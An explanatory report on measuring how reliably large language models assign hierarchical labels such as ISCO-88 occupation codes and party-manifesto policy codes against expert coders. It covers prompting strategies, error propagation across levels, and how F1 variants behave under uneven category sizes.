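# How reliably large language models assign hierarchical category labels, measured against human experts

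## What is a hierarchical label, and who decides that it is right?

Hierarchical text classification means sorting texts into categories that sit inside larger categories. Statistical offices do it when they turn people's descriptions of their jobs into occupation codes, and political scientists do it when they code election programmes by policy topic. Trained people did this work by hand for decades. Researchers and institutions now also use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text and respond to written instructions, and check the results against labels from people. How informative these checks are depends on how the categories fit together and how people chose the labels.

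### Categories inside categories

A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories arranged in levels, where every category below the top level has exactly one parent. A leaf is a category with nothing beneath it, the most specific label available. A label's path is the chain of categories from the top level down to that label.

In ISCO-88, the 1988 edition of the International Standard Classification of Occupations, a job's four-digit code gives its full path, because each digit after the first narrows the category. Elias and Birch (1994), in *ISCO 88 (COM)*, a guide to the European Union's variant of the scheme, use the example of a nuclear physicist. The job belongs to major group 2 (professionals), sub-major group 21 (physical, mathematical and engineering science professionals), minor group 211 (physicists, chemists and related professionals) and unit group 2111 (physicists and astronomers).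 The scheme has 10 major groups, 28 sub-major groups, 116 minor groups and 390 unit groups, 544 categories in all. The UN Statistics Division's *International Standard Classification of Occupations 88 (ISCO-88)* gives 118 minor groups instead of 116, and notes that ISCO-08 has replaced the scheme, though researchers still work with data in the older codes.

The first digit mostly reflects skill. Eight of the ten major groups correspond to four skill levels, defined largely by schooling. Five of those eight share one level and differ by field of work. So two jobs with nearly the same daily tasks can have different first digits if one requires more training.

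The Manifesto Project's scheme is shallower. Since 1979 the project's political scientists have collected and coded election programmes to compare what parties stand for across countries and over time. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) lists 56 categories in seven policy domains. The first digit of a code gives the domain, and the other two number the categories within it. For example, 501 is Environmental Protection and 504 is Welfare State Expansion, both in domain 5, Welfare and Quality of Life. There is no intermediate category "50", so a path has only two steps.

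Coders apply these codes to quasi-sentences, pieces of text that each express one political idea. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two quasi-sentences. The project then reports what share of a programme went to each category, and researchers use those shares to place parties on a left–right scale. Putting a quasi-sentence in the wrong category therefore shifts the measurement a little, even when that category is closely related to the right one.

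### One path, a shorter path, or several

*Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (Plaud, Labeau and colleagues, 2024) defines hierarchical labels formally. In a tree of categories, *A*(*y*) is the category *y* together with all its ancestors. Anyone who gives a text the label *y* implicitly gives it every label in *A*(*y*), since a text about physicists is also about professionals. In the strictest set-up, a text's full set of labels is *Y* = *A*(*l*) for some leaf *l*, so the labels form a single path down the tree to that leaf.

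Manifesto coding comes close to this. Volkens allows only one category per quasi-sentence, except that a statement about the national effects of European policy gets one code for Europe and another for the national issue. A quasi-sentence that fits none of the 56 categories gets 000. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) built a test of 150,000 quasi-sentences from the project's data and removed the 000 cases, which leaves a one-path problem. A model can still answer 000, but that answer counts as wrong.

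Occupation coding often has to let the path stop at any category, so that *Y* = *A*(*y*) for a *y* that need not be a leaf. If a person has written only "office clerk", a coder can fill the remaining places with zeros and enter 4100. A final zero does not always mean that information is missing, however. It does in 1140, a senior official of a special-interest organisation whose kind the coder could not determine, but 1210, directors and chief executives, is a full leaf, the only unit group in minor group 121. Early stopping also complicates scoring. If the reference code is 6110, market gardeners and crop growers, and a model answers 6111, field crop and vegetable growers, a digit-by-digit comparison counts an error at the fourth digit, although the answer lies inside the category that the expert chose.

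In other tasks, a text may carry several labels, as when a patient's record contains two unrelated diagnoses. The full label set is then a union of several paths through the hierarchy, and an exact-match check is no longer enough, because a model can find one diagnosis and miss the other. A model that judges every category separately can also give inconsistent answers, accepting a child category but rejecting its parent. Plaud and colleagues call a prediction coherent when it includes all the ancestors of every category in it. This report's two recurring examples, ISCO-88 and the manifesto codes, use one label per text, apart from the European exception.

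### How expert labels come about

An expert coder is a person trained in the subject or in the codebook, which contains the written definitions and decision rules for assigning categories. Researchers score a model against an expert's label, called the reference label. They often call it the "gold standard" instead, which suggests more certainty than the labeling procedures can support.

The Manifesto Project hires country experts, usually political scientists who are native speakers of the language (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski, 2016, *The Manifesto Corpus*). After training with extensive feedback from a supervisor, the experts split each programme into quasi-sentences and code them. Volkens requires new coders to pass a reliability test before they code a real programme, and asks them to translate doubtful sentences into English and send them to the supervisor, who decides how to code them.

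Much of the codebook deals with sentences that fit two categories. "We want more social security for workers" could go under 504, Welfare State Expansion, or 701, Labour Groups. Volkens's rule is to choose the specific policy over the social group, so the sentence goes under 504. Agriculture is the exception, and a promise of subsidies to farmers goes under 703 however specific the policy. Another rule reserves 408, general economic goals, for statements that fit nothing more precise. These rules don't follow from the ordinary meaning of the category titles, so a clever reader without the codebook would get many such cases "wrong" but could defend every answer.

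Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, point out that nearly every manifesto had been coded only once, by one person. They had trained coders code sample texts and compared the results with the project's own published codings. They concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem, and advised simplifying the scheme significantly. Merz and colleagues, who built the project's text corpus, consider its reliability acceptable and credit the training. The two assessments are five years apart and may partly reflect different training. Only an experiment with several coders per text can measure the problem, because most of the published labels come from a single coder.

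AsiaLymph, a hospital-based study of lymphoma in eastern Asia, used a more careful procedure. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests a language-model system on the study's roughly 36,000 job entries. Two study centres coded the entries independently, in the original Chinese, using a national classification, and a third expert settled cases where they differed. The study's researchers then converted the national codes to ISCO-88, which added some ambiguity where one national code matched several international ones. The coders had no previous experience and learned on the job with feedback, so "expert" here means trained in this task.

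Double coding followed by a tiebreak from a third person is one form of adjudication. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a set of teaching notes from Third Bit, lists other options, such as having the coders talk until they agree or reporting the unresolved cases as they are. The notes also warn against letting coders discuss each item before they write down a label, since high agreement then shows only that they talked. An easily overlooked drawback of adjudication is that once the third expert has decided, a disputed label looks the same as one the first two coders agreed on immediately.

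### Texts with no single correct code

Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from the text itself. Job descriptions in large health studies are often two to four words long (AsiaLymph's have a median of ten). Langezaal and colleagues state that such descriptions have no single objective code, apart from the examples printed in the classification's index.

Their bookkeeper example shows why. ISCO-88 has code 3433 for bookkeepers and code 4121 for accounting and bookkeeping clerks. The tasks are much the same, but the skill levels differ, so the codes differ from the first digit on. A person who writes "bookkeeping, trading company" has not given their skill level, so the coder has to rely on a rule, the person's earlier jobs, or a guess.

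Managers are harder to classify. ISCO-88 puts them in sub-major group 12 (corporate managers) if their enterprise requires more than two managers, and in group 13 (general managers) otherwise. Few surveys collect that number, so the European variant uses the number of employees instead and puts managers of organisations with fewer than ten employees in group 13. The only manager of a forty-person workshop therefore belongs in group 13 under the original test but in group 12 under the European one. A respondent who writes only "manager" has not given enough information for either test.

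Elias and Birch offer priority rules for jobs that truly combine tasks. Production takes priority over selling, so a person who bakes bread and sells it is a baker. If the tasks require different levels of skill, the highest level determines the code. They add that some judgement and adjustment to national circumstances will be necessary. Langezaal and colleagues report that, across studies, two coders reach the same occupation code in 44% to 89% of cases, and that even one coder may code the same description differently in another session.

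### What the model has to go on

Labelling is zero-shot when a model works from instructions alone, and few-shot when the instructions include a handful of labelled examples. Some studies are hard to classify as one or the other. Li and Fang describe their models as "instruction-only", meaning that nobody retrained them on the project's data. But their prompt includes eight short examples along with the 56 category titles and some decision rules, which makes it few-shot in the usual sense. Langezaal and colleagues use no expert-coded job entries, so their model has no examples of how AsiaLymph's coders handled real cases. Their software finds the 30 entries in the ISCO-88 index that most resemble a job description, and a language model narrows these to five and then picks one. The index entries do give the model definitions and typical job titles.

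Models and experts often work from different information, too. Volkens tells coders to read the whole paragraph first, and to give a sentence that only links others the code of the sentences around it. Li and Fang's models see one quasi-sentence at a time. The 150,000 include 590 groups of identical quasi-sentences from the same manifesto, and the experts' codes conflict in 161 of these groups. Some conflicts are surely mistakes. Others may be what the codebook requires, since "we will take several measures" belongs under agriculture in one paragraph and under education in another. A model that sees only the sentence cannot match both codes.

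The gap can be wider for jobs. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that AsiaLymph's coders checked company websites to learn how large employers were, which the researchers' model could not do.

### Counting matches

Researchers compare two sets of labels using a confusion table, which has a row for each reference label and a column for each label from the model. A full table for ISCO-88 would have hundreds of rows. The invented table below covers 100 job descriptions and combines all but two occupations into one category.

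| Reference label | Model: bookkeeper (3433) | Model: accounting clerk (4121) | Model: any other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper (3433) | 5 | 14 | 1 | 20 |
| Accounting clerk (4121) | 1 | 27 | 2 | 30 |
| Any other | 2 | 4 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 8 | 45 | 47 | 100 |

The matches lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all items, here (5 + 27 + 44) / 100, or 76%. When the labels are complete codes at the most specific level, this measure is called exact accuracy.

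Precision and recall are calculated for one category at a time. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that agree with the reference, and recall is the share of the reference cases in that category that the model found. The model answered "bookkeeper" 8 times and matched the reference 5 times, a precision of 62.5%. The reference has 20 bookkeepers, of whom the model found 5, a recall of 25%. For accounting clerks, precision is 60% (27 of 45) and recall is 90% (27 of 30). The model's overall accuracy is 76%, even though it misses three in four bookkeepers and labels most of them as clerks. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and the kappa statistic adjusts agreement for chance, but both have complications.

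The arithmetic would be the same if the columns came from a second human coder instead of a model. If the second coder's labels then became the reference, accuracy would stay at 76%, but precision and recall would swap values. We can't tell from the counts who was right. Somebody makes that judgement by deciding whose labels go in the rows as the reference.

### Matching the experts and being right

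A sentence like "the model labels 76% of the texts correctly" therefore makes two claims, that the model gave the same labels as the experts and that those labels are right. The table can support only the first, because the second needs further evidence about the experts. Content analysts have long worked with this limit. *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey for computational linguists by Artstein and Poesio, describes the usual assumption that hand-coded data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree. But agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because coders who share a mistaken habit also agree.

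How much matching the experts differs from being right depends on the scheme. No fact outside the codebook settles whether a line in a party programme belongs under 503 or 504. The right code is the one a coder reaches by applying the rules carefully, and where the rules don't decide, Volkens leaves it to the coder to find the argument's most important concern. Being right can then mean little more than matching well-trained coders, provided those coders applied the rules carefully, which Mikhaylov and colleagues doubt.

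Occupation codes depend on facts, such as how many managers a firm has and how much skill a job requires, that hold whether or not anyone recorded them. Many managers in AsiaLymph have the code 1210, and Langezaal and colleagues think the coders may have learned to use it for "manager" or "boss" unless the entry indicated another code. Their model tended to choose codes for managers of small firms. If the coders did follow that habit, telling the model in the prompt to do the same would raise its measured accuracy without giving it any more information about the size of the firms.

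## How do mistakes pass from one level to the next?

A label in a taxonomy can be wrong at one level or at all of them, but a confusion table counts every wrong label alike. If a model codes a manifesto sentence about pensions as 503 (equality) when the reference is 504 (welfare expansion), the domain is still right, and researchers call this a within-branch error. If it answers 701 (labour groups), both levels are wrong, which is a cross-branch error. How often each kind occurs depends partly on how the researcher asks for the label.

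### Three ways to ask

The simplest way to get ISCO-88 codes from a language model is flat prompting, which lists all 390 unit groups and asks for one. Software then fills in the higher levels by looking up the parents of the chosen unit group. Full-path prompting lists the same unit groups with their ancestors written in front of them, in the format "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease", and asks for a whole path. Top-down prompting starts with only the ten major groups. The model picks one, a new prompt lists the sub-major groups inside it, and this continues until the model picks a unit group in the fourth prompt.

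With top-down prompting, the model cannot correct a mistake it made at a higher level. For the bookkeeper in the earlier example, it has to choose between technicians and associate professionals (group 3) and clerks (group 4) before it sees either bookkeeping title. If it chooses clerks, code 3433 never appears on a later list, and the best answer left is 4121.

Flat prompting avoids errors at higher levels that would carry down, but the whole path then depends on a single choice among hundreds of titles, with no parent categories to show what each title covers. If the same title occurs under two parents, software can't tell which path the answer refers to. Full-path prompting supplies the context by repeating the parent's name before each of its children, which makes the prompt long. A model can also write a path that doesn't exist by joining one parent to another parent's child, and nobody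 will notice unless they check the answers against the taxonomy.

The three prompts also differ in cost. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, tried all three on the same texts and counted the average number of input tokens per text. The texts came from two collections, one of research papers in a two-level scheme and one of Amazon reviews in a three-level scheme.

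| Prompt | Papers, no examples | Papers, 20 examples | Reviews, no examples | Reviews, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 833 | 6,327 | 1,337 | 3,425 |
| Full path | 1,249 | 6,822 | 3,354 | 5,575 |
| Top-down (all steps) | 784 | 11,755 | 511 | 6,473 |

The answers took 13 tokens at most, so nearly all the tokens are in the input. Without examples, top-down prompting uses the fewest, because the model never sees the full list of labels. On the reviews, it used less than a sixth as many tokens as the full-path prompt. Adding examples reverses this, because every step repeats them. On the two-level scheme, 20 examples added about 5,500 tokens to the flat prompt and 11,000 to the top-down one.

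### Multiplying down the levels

Suppose a model finds the right major group for 900 of 1,000 job descriptions. If it also gets the second digit right for 90% of those, 810 are still correct. The same accuracy at the third level leaves 729, and at the fourth about 656. A model that is 90% accurate at each of four levels therefore assigns the right most detailed category about 66% of the time.

The 90% at each lower level is a conditional accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly at one level among those already correct at the level above. If *a*₁ is the accuracy at the top level and *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄ are the conditional accuracies below it, then

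leaf accuracy = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄

The formula is an arithmetic identity. In the example, 900/1,000 × 810/900 × 729/810 × 656/729 = 656/1,000, because the other terms cancel. To reach 90% accuracy at the leaf of a four-level taxonomy, a model needs about 97.4% at each level.

The product equals leaf accuracy under two conditions. A text that is labeled correctly at one level must be correct at every level above it, and all the rates must come from the same answers to the same texts. Flat prompting meets the first condition whenever each category has one parent, since software derives the upper levels from the leaf. Top-down prompting also meets it, because a model that picks a wrong branch can't return to the right one. If a leaf can match the reference while its parent doesn't, the product is lower than the true leaf accuracy. The formula doesn't require mistakes at different levels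 to be independent.

The conditional accuracy *a*₃ covers only the texts the model labeled correctly at the first two levels. Those tend to be the easy ones, so *a*₃ can overstate the model's skill at third-level distinctions. Suppose a model labels 2,000 job descriptions, half of them detailed and half vague, and at each level it gets 90% of the remaining detailed ones right and 50% of the remaining vague ones. It labels 1,400 correctly at the top level (70%), 1,060 of those at the second (76%), and 854 of those at the third (81%). Conditional accuracy rises because the vague descriptions drop out faster, although the model does no better on either kind from one level to the next. Assuming 70% accuracy at every level would predict that 34% of all the descriptions are right at the third level, but the actual figure is 43%.

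Real data show the same effect. In Li and Fang's test on manifesto sentences, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2026, chose the right domain for 53.4% of sentences and the right code for 34.1%, a conditional accuracy of 64%. When the researchers supplied the correct domain for every sentence and listed only its codes, the model chose the right code for 55%. The sentences whose domain it had missed were evidently harder at the code level too. The other three small models in the comparison also scored three to five points below their conditional accuracy when given the correct domain. A project that improves its top-level labels should therefore not expect the old conditional accuracy to hold for the texts whose labels it has corrected.

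### The three prompts on the same texts

Yoshimura and Kashima use two collections. The Web of Science collection contains research abstracts labelled at two levels, with 7 domains and 136 narrower fields. The Amazon collection has three levels, with 6, 62 and 309 product categories. Neither set of reference labels comes from expert coders. The Web of Science labels are the domains and keywords attached to each article, and the Amazon labels are the shop's own product categories, which may not be clear from a short review.

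The researchers drew 1,800 test texts from each collection, after a check meant to exclude texts that the model had memorised in training. They ran each prompt with 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 randomly chosen examples. The model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which was small and cheap even then, so the scores are outdated. The relationships between the scores are still informative, most clearly in the Amazon results without examples.

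| Prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Leaf | Product of the conditional accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Full path | 0.817 | 0.591 | 0.491 | 0.459 |
| Top-down | 0.847 | 0.576 | 0.436 | 0.434 |

In the top-down row, the model chose the right top category for 84.7% of reviews, the right second-level category for 68% of those, and the right leaf for 75.4% of the reviews still correct after two levels. Multiplying these rates gives 0.434, which differs from the reported 0.436 by about three reviews. Of the reviews that ended with a wrong leaf, about 27% went wrong at the first level, 48% at the second and 25% at the third.

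With full-path prompting, the model chose the correct leaf for 49.1% of reviews, but it got both the second and third levels right for only 46.2% (0.591 × 0.782). In roughly 50 of the 1,800 reviews, then, it matched the reference leaf but not the reference second-level category. The likely explanations are that the model wrote paths that aren't in the taxonomy or that the same leaf title occurs under more than one parent. Yoshimura and Kashima don't say which it was. If the second and third levels both have to be right, the lead of full-path over top-down prompting shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.8.

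The three prompts performed about equally well on the research papers. Their best leaf accuracies were 0.440 (flat), 0.434 (full path) and 0.437 (top-down), and the sampling error with 1,800 texts is about two points either way. Without examples, the model found the right domain for 61.6% of papers with the top-down prompt and 67.7% with the flat prompt, even though the flat prompt never asked for a domain. The flat prompt's leaf titles show what each domain covers, which is not clear from a list of seven domain names. Similarly, nobody would guess from the domain names that the manifesto scheme puts farm subsidies under Social Groups. The top-down prompt made up the difference at the second level, where its conditional accuracy was 65%, against 58% for the flat prompt. Part of that advantage comes from the shorter list and part from the selection of easy texts, and these figures can't separate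 the two.

For comparison, Yoshimura and Kashima trained HPT, a specialised classifier from 2022, on 1,250 labelled texts from each collection. HPT was clearly the most accurate on the papers, with a leaf accuracy of 0.571. They write that it generally did better on the reviews too, but their results don't support this. Its leaf accuracy there was 0.377, against 0.490 for the best top-down run and 0.532 for the best full-path run. HPT had only about four training texts per leaf on the reviews, compared with nine on the papers, so the reversal is not very surprising.

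### What examples add

Randomly chosen examples helped in this experiment, and most of the gain often came from the first one. On the papers, one example raised the flat prompt's leaf accuracy from 0.393 to 0.427, and 19 more added less than 0.01. The gain was larger on the reviews, where 20 examples raised the flat prompt's leaf accuracy from 0.257 to 0.392. In the top-down runs on the reviews, examples did not improve first-level accuracy, which fell from 0.847 to 0.828, but conditional accuracy at the leaf rose from 75% to 85%.

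Twenty random examples can illustrate at most 20 of 309 leaves, so choosing examples that resemble the text being labelled seems better. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, in *Retrieval-style In-context Learning for Few-shot Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024). They trained a small program on a few labelled texts per leaf and used it to find, for each new text, the three most similar labelled texts with different labels. The similarity score gives deeper levels more weight, in the ratio 1:2:4 for a taxonomy with three levels. The language model then worked down the levels, choosing only among categories in the three examples' labels.

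On the Web of Science papers, micro-F1 was 55.4 without any examples. With one labelled text available per leaf, random examples raised it only to 56.4, while retrieved examples raised it to 68.9. Micro-F1 here pools the decisions at both levels, so these scores are higher than leaf accuracy would be. Much of the benefit of retrieval came from pruning the list of candidate categories. When Chen and colleagues kept the retrieved examples but stopped pruning, the score dropped to 60.4.

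With a shortlist, an early mistake still can't be corrected, because the model can't choose a label that the retrieval step left out. Langezaal and colleagues' occupation coder, which uses a shortlist of 30 index entries, has the same weakness. Good retrieval can also make the model unnecessary. With eight labelled texts per leaf, copying the label of the most similar text scored 79.0, while passing the three best matches to GPT-3.5 scored 76.9. The gap was slightly wider with sixteen.

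### Combining several prompts

If no single prompt is best, one could use several and combine their answers by vote. In *Ensembling Prompting Strategies for Zero-Shot Hierarchical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much the choice of prompt matters. They compared flat, full-path and top-down prompts, two prompts that show the whole tree at once, and versions that allow several answers. With GPT-3.5, the best single prompt was full-path on research papers, flat on Wikipedia articles and top-down on Amazon reviews. On the Wikipedia articles, the flat prompt had a micro-F1 of 82.1 and the top-down prompt 78.4.

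Their results also conflict with those of Yoshimura and Kashima. Both teams ran GPT-4o mini on samples of the same public collection of Amazon reviews. Xia and colleagues found that top-down prompting beat full-path prompting by almost five points, whereas Yoshimura and Kashima had found that full-path prompting did better at the leaf. The studies used different measures (micro-F1 over all levels against leaf accuracy), numbers of leaves (472 against 309), wording and sampling settings. Because the ranking of prompts changes this easily, a researcher with a different taxonomy can infer very little from it.

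Taking a majority vote separately at each level of a hierarchy can produce labels that don't form a path. In a worked example from Xia and colleagues, the top-level category B gets 80% of the votes. At the second level, E gets 60% and D gets 20%. At the leaf level, H gets 60% and I gets 40%. But H belongs to D and I belongs to E, so the winning labels, B–E–H, form a path that doesn't exist. In their tests, 8% to 24% of majority votes gave such impossible results.

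Their remedy is to score only the paths that exist. A path's score is the product of the vote shares of its categories, with each share raised to the power of its level:

score = *f*₁ × *f*₂² × *f*₃³

B–E–I scores 0.8 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.018, higher than B–D–H at 0.8 × 0.2² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.007. Because of the exponents, weak support at a deep level lowers the score more than weak support near the top.

With GPT-3.5, the combined vote raised micro-F1 from 82.1 for the best single prompt to 91.9 on the Wikipedia articles, and from 62.3 to 67.1 on the reviews. Stronger models gained less. On the reviews, DeepSeek-R1 went from 70.1 to 71.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 69.8 to 70.7. The vote took about 11,500 input tokens and nine seconds per Wikipedia article, against 816 tokens and under a second for the flat prompt, though it still cost less than one cent per text. It is unclear how much the variety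 of prompts contributes. Giving GPT-3.5 one whole-tree prompt forty times, with the same voting rule, cost about as much and scored 90.6 on the Wikipedia articles. Voting reduces errors that vary between answers, but it won't correct a mistake if every prompt leads the model to misread a category in the same way.

### Descending or asking once: newer tests

Tests from the past year or so have given mixed results on whether top-down prompting beats a single question, and a tradeoff in the method seems to explain much of the difference. Top-down prompting shortens the list of categories at each step, which helps models that handle long lists poorly. But it also makes the model commit early, which hurts when the upper categories are vague.

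Shorter lists can improve results greatly. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 every path in the Web of Science scheme in one prompt without examples, it scored 26.7, compared with 55.4 when it went down level by level. *MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in a scheme for governments' attitudes towards other countries. Its five upper categories, such as verbal cooperation and material conflict, divide into more specific ones such as tighter sanctions. Three doctoral students coded 356 test items. Accuracy at the second level was 76.6% when the second prompt listed only the subcategories of the first answer, and 16.9% when one prompt covered both levels. The low second figure suggests that the single prompt was overloaded and therefore a weak baseline. Ma and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate from step to step in deeper hierarchies.

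*Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (Shahi and Hummel, 2026) shows that accumulation in a test of four open models from 2024, which sorted 24,911 research papers into 4 domains, 14 subjects and 40 topics. Top-down prompting beat single prompts with or without examples, but the best model's accuracy still fell from 90.1% for domains to 80.5% for subjects and about 50% for topics. Exact accuracy may be lower, because some of the scoring methods accept answers that only resemble the reference label in spelling or meaning. Dividing each figure by the one before gives conditional accuracies of about 89% for subjects and 62% for topics, so most of the loss came at the topic level, after which there was no further step for errors to affect.

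Early commitment reduced accuracy more in *Follow My Lead* (2025), which tested how well models name logical fallacies. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o labelled 42% to 44% of cases correctly when asked directly, but only 25% to 26% when they worked through three tiers. Most errors arose at the second tier. The models could revise an earlier choice but rarely did, and they usually picked whatever fitted the choice they had already made.

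*MYOPIA* (2026) reports a similar loss for images, where asking a tree of questions step by step did worse than asking one direct question in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those datasets, such as handwritten digits, have no natural hierarchy, so the result applies only partly to occupation or policy codes.

In Li and Fang's experiment, asking for the domain before the code hardly improved accuracy for most models. They asked for both in a single reply, with all 56 code titles visible throughout, and compared this with the flat prompt on 30,000 sentences. Exact accuracy rose by 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano, 2.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.8 for Qwen Flash. Mistral Small, the weakest of the four, gained 8.6 points. The models followed the procedure almost perfectly, giving a code that matched the stated domain at least 99.9% of the time, but most of their codes were still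 wrong. This design lets a model see the codes before it chooses a domain, but it also gives up the advantage of a shorter list, which may be why accuracy changed so little.

In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026), models named the specific propaganda technique and then the broad category in a single answer. This method often did worse than asking for the broad category directly, but after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task), it matched or beat the direct question in most cases.

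How much a project can gain by fixing its first step depends on the share of final errors that start there. In *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026), a chain of three trained classifiers got all three levels right for 71.7% of 1,321 texts. Of the errors, 19.6% began at the first stage, so improving the later stages could not fix them. *HCRE* (2026) uses a language model to sort relations between people, places and other entities into a tree, and a second prompt checks the model's choice at each level before it moves on to the next. This check raised accuracy and reduced the share of errors inherited from the level above, at every level of the tree.

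## What does an F1 score hide when categories are uneven?

Several of the comparisons above rest on F1 scores, including the tests of retrieved examples and of voting between prompts. F1 combines precision and recall for one category. In the earlier table of 100 job descriptions, the model had a precision of 62.5% for bookkeepers and a recall of 25%. Their ordinary average is about 44%. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower figure:

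F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.36

The same number comes straight from the counts. If TP (true positives) is the number of texts the model rightly put in the category, FP (false positives) the number it wrongly put there, and FN (false negatives) the number it missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For bookkeepers that is 10 / (10 + 3 + 15).

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the F1 score to a 1979 information retrieval textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen, who wanted one number for how well a search returns relevant documents. A search has only one category of interest, the relevant documents, but a taxonomy has dozens or hundreds, so a study has to average their F1 scores. The choice of average matters most when the categories differ in size.

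### One set of labels, three averages

Suppose 1,000 texts belong to three categories, with 900 in A, 80 in B and 20 in C. A model labels every A text and half the B texts correctly, but labels the other B texts and all the C texts as A.

| Category | Reference texts | Texts the model put there | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 960 | 900 | 93.8% | 100% | 0.97 |
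| B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 |

Micro F1 pools the counts from all categories before calculating the score. There are 940 matches, and each of the 60 wrong labels counts as both a false positive for A and a false negative for B or C, so micro F1 is 1,880 / (1,880 + 60 + 60) = 0.94. This equals the accuracy. When every text has one reference label and gets one label from the model, total false positives and total false negatives both equal the number of errors, so the formula reduces to matches divided by texts. The equality fails if texts can carry several labels, or if a model sometimes gives no usable answer, which adds a false negative without a false positive. It also fails for scores pooled over all the levels of a taxonomy, which give partial credit for near misses.

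Macro F1 is the plain average of the categories' scores, here (0.97 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.54. Weighted F1 multiplies each score by the category's share of the texts, which gives 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.67 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.92.

The same set of labels scores 0.94 on accuracy, 0.92 on weighted F1, 0.54 on macro F1 and 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance. The two high scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every text an A without reading it would get an accuracy of 0.90 and a weighted F1 of 0.85, though its macro F1 would be only 0.32. How much the errors matter depends on what the labels are for. If A, B and C were policy codes and a researcher wanted their shares of a party's programme, the model's labels would give 96% A, 4% B and no C, and the researcher might conclude that the party never mentions C.

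### Why the lower levels are more uneven

Categories get smaller further down a taxonomy because a child category can't contain more texts than its parent. A sample of 1,000 job descriptions has on average 100 for each of ISCO-88's ten major groups and fewer than three for each of its 390 unit groups.

Uneven splits also compound at each level of a hierarchy. Suppose every category divides into two children, one with 80% of its texts and one with 20%. At the first level, the larger category is four times the size of the smaller. At the third level, the largest category has 51.2% of all the texts and the smallest has 0.8%, a ratio of 64 to 1. Real taxonomies can be less uneven if their designers divided the big categories more finely, but they can also have very few texts in their lowest categories. In a dataset that Plaud and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles, about half the labels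 have fewer than ten texts.

Macro F1 and accuracy can therefore differ more at the leaves, and either can be higher. In *A Simple and Effective Framework for Strict Zero-Shot Hierarchical Classification*, Bhambhoria, Chen and Zhu (2023) turned public collections into leaf-only tasks with many rare categories. On a two-level version of Amazon's beauty products, their baseline classifier had an accuracy of 60.8 and a macro F1 of 51.2. On a version with up to five levels, the figures were 41.7 and 49.4, presumably because the classifier did better on some small categories than on the large ones. (Both scores are averaged over the model's top one, three and five guesses.) The best combination of models on the deeper version also depended on the measure. One had the highest accuracy, 44.0, while another had the highest macro F1, 50.0, but an accuracy of only 40.8. These models are long out of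 date, but the two measures could also rank newer models differently.

### The same model on a different corpus

F1 depends on prevalence, the share of texts that truly belong to a category. Suppose a model finds 80% of the texts about environmental protection and wrongly assigns that category to 2% of all other texts. The table shows the results for sets of 10,000 texts.

| Prevalence | Found | Wrongly included | Missed | Precision | F1 |
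|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 200 | 82% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 20 | 29% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 2 | 4% | 0.07 |

The model behaves identically in every row. When the category is rare, though, even a small error rate among the other texts produces more false positives than there are true cases to find. With prevalence *π*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

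F1 = 2*πr* / (*π* + *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through a similar case with a false-positive rate of 10%. When prevalence drops from 50% to 0.1%, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016, but accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90. Accuracy rises because the model is better at rejecting texts outside the category than at finding those in it, and at the lower prevalence more texts are outside it.

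This matters for benchmarks because their builders often even out the categories to test the rare ones properly. Li and Fang drew 150,000 manifesto sentences from a pool of 549,968, taking at most 5,000 per code and every available sentence for the rarest codes, so each code has between 435 and 5,000. They warn that the scores reflect this mixture, not the natural frequency of the codes. A code with 435 sentences makes up 0.29% of the benchmark but 0.08% of the pool. If a model finds half of those sentences and wrongly assigns the code to 0.1% of the others, its F1 for the code is 0.54 on the benchmark and 0.36 on the pool.

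The opposite happens to common codes, because the benchmark underrepresents them. Overall accuracy on whole manifestos could therefore be higher or lower than on the benchmark, depending on whether the model is better at common codes or rare ones.

A researcher can correct for this to some extent. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes rescaling the confusion table so that each reference category has the share expected in the new corpus. Precision can also be projected from recall:

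projected precision = recall × expected share of the category / share of the new texts that the model puts in it

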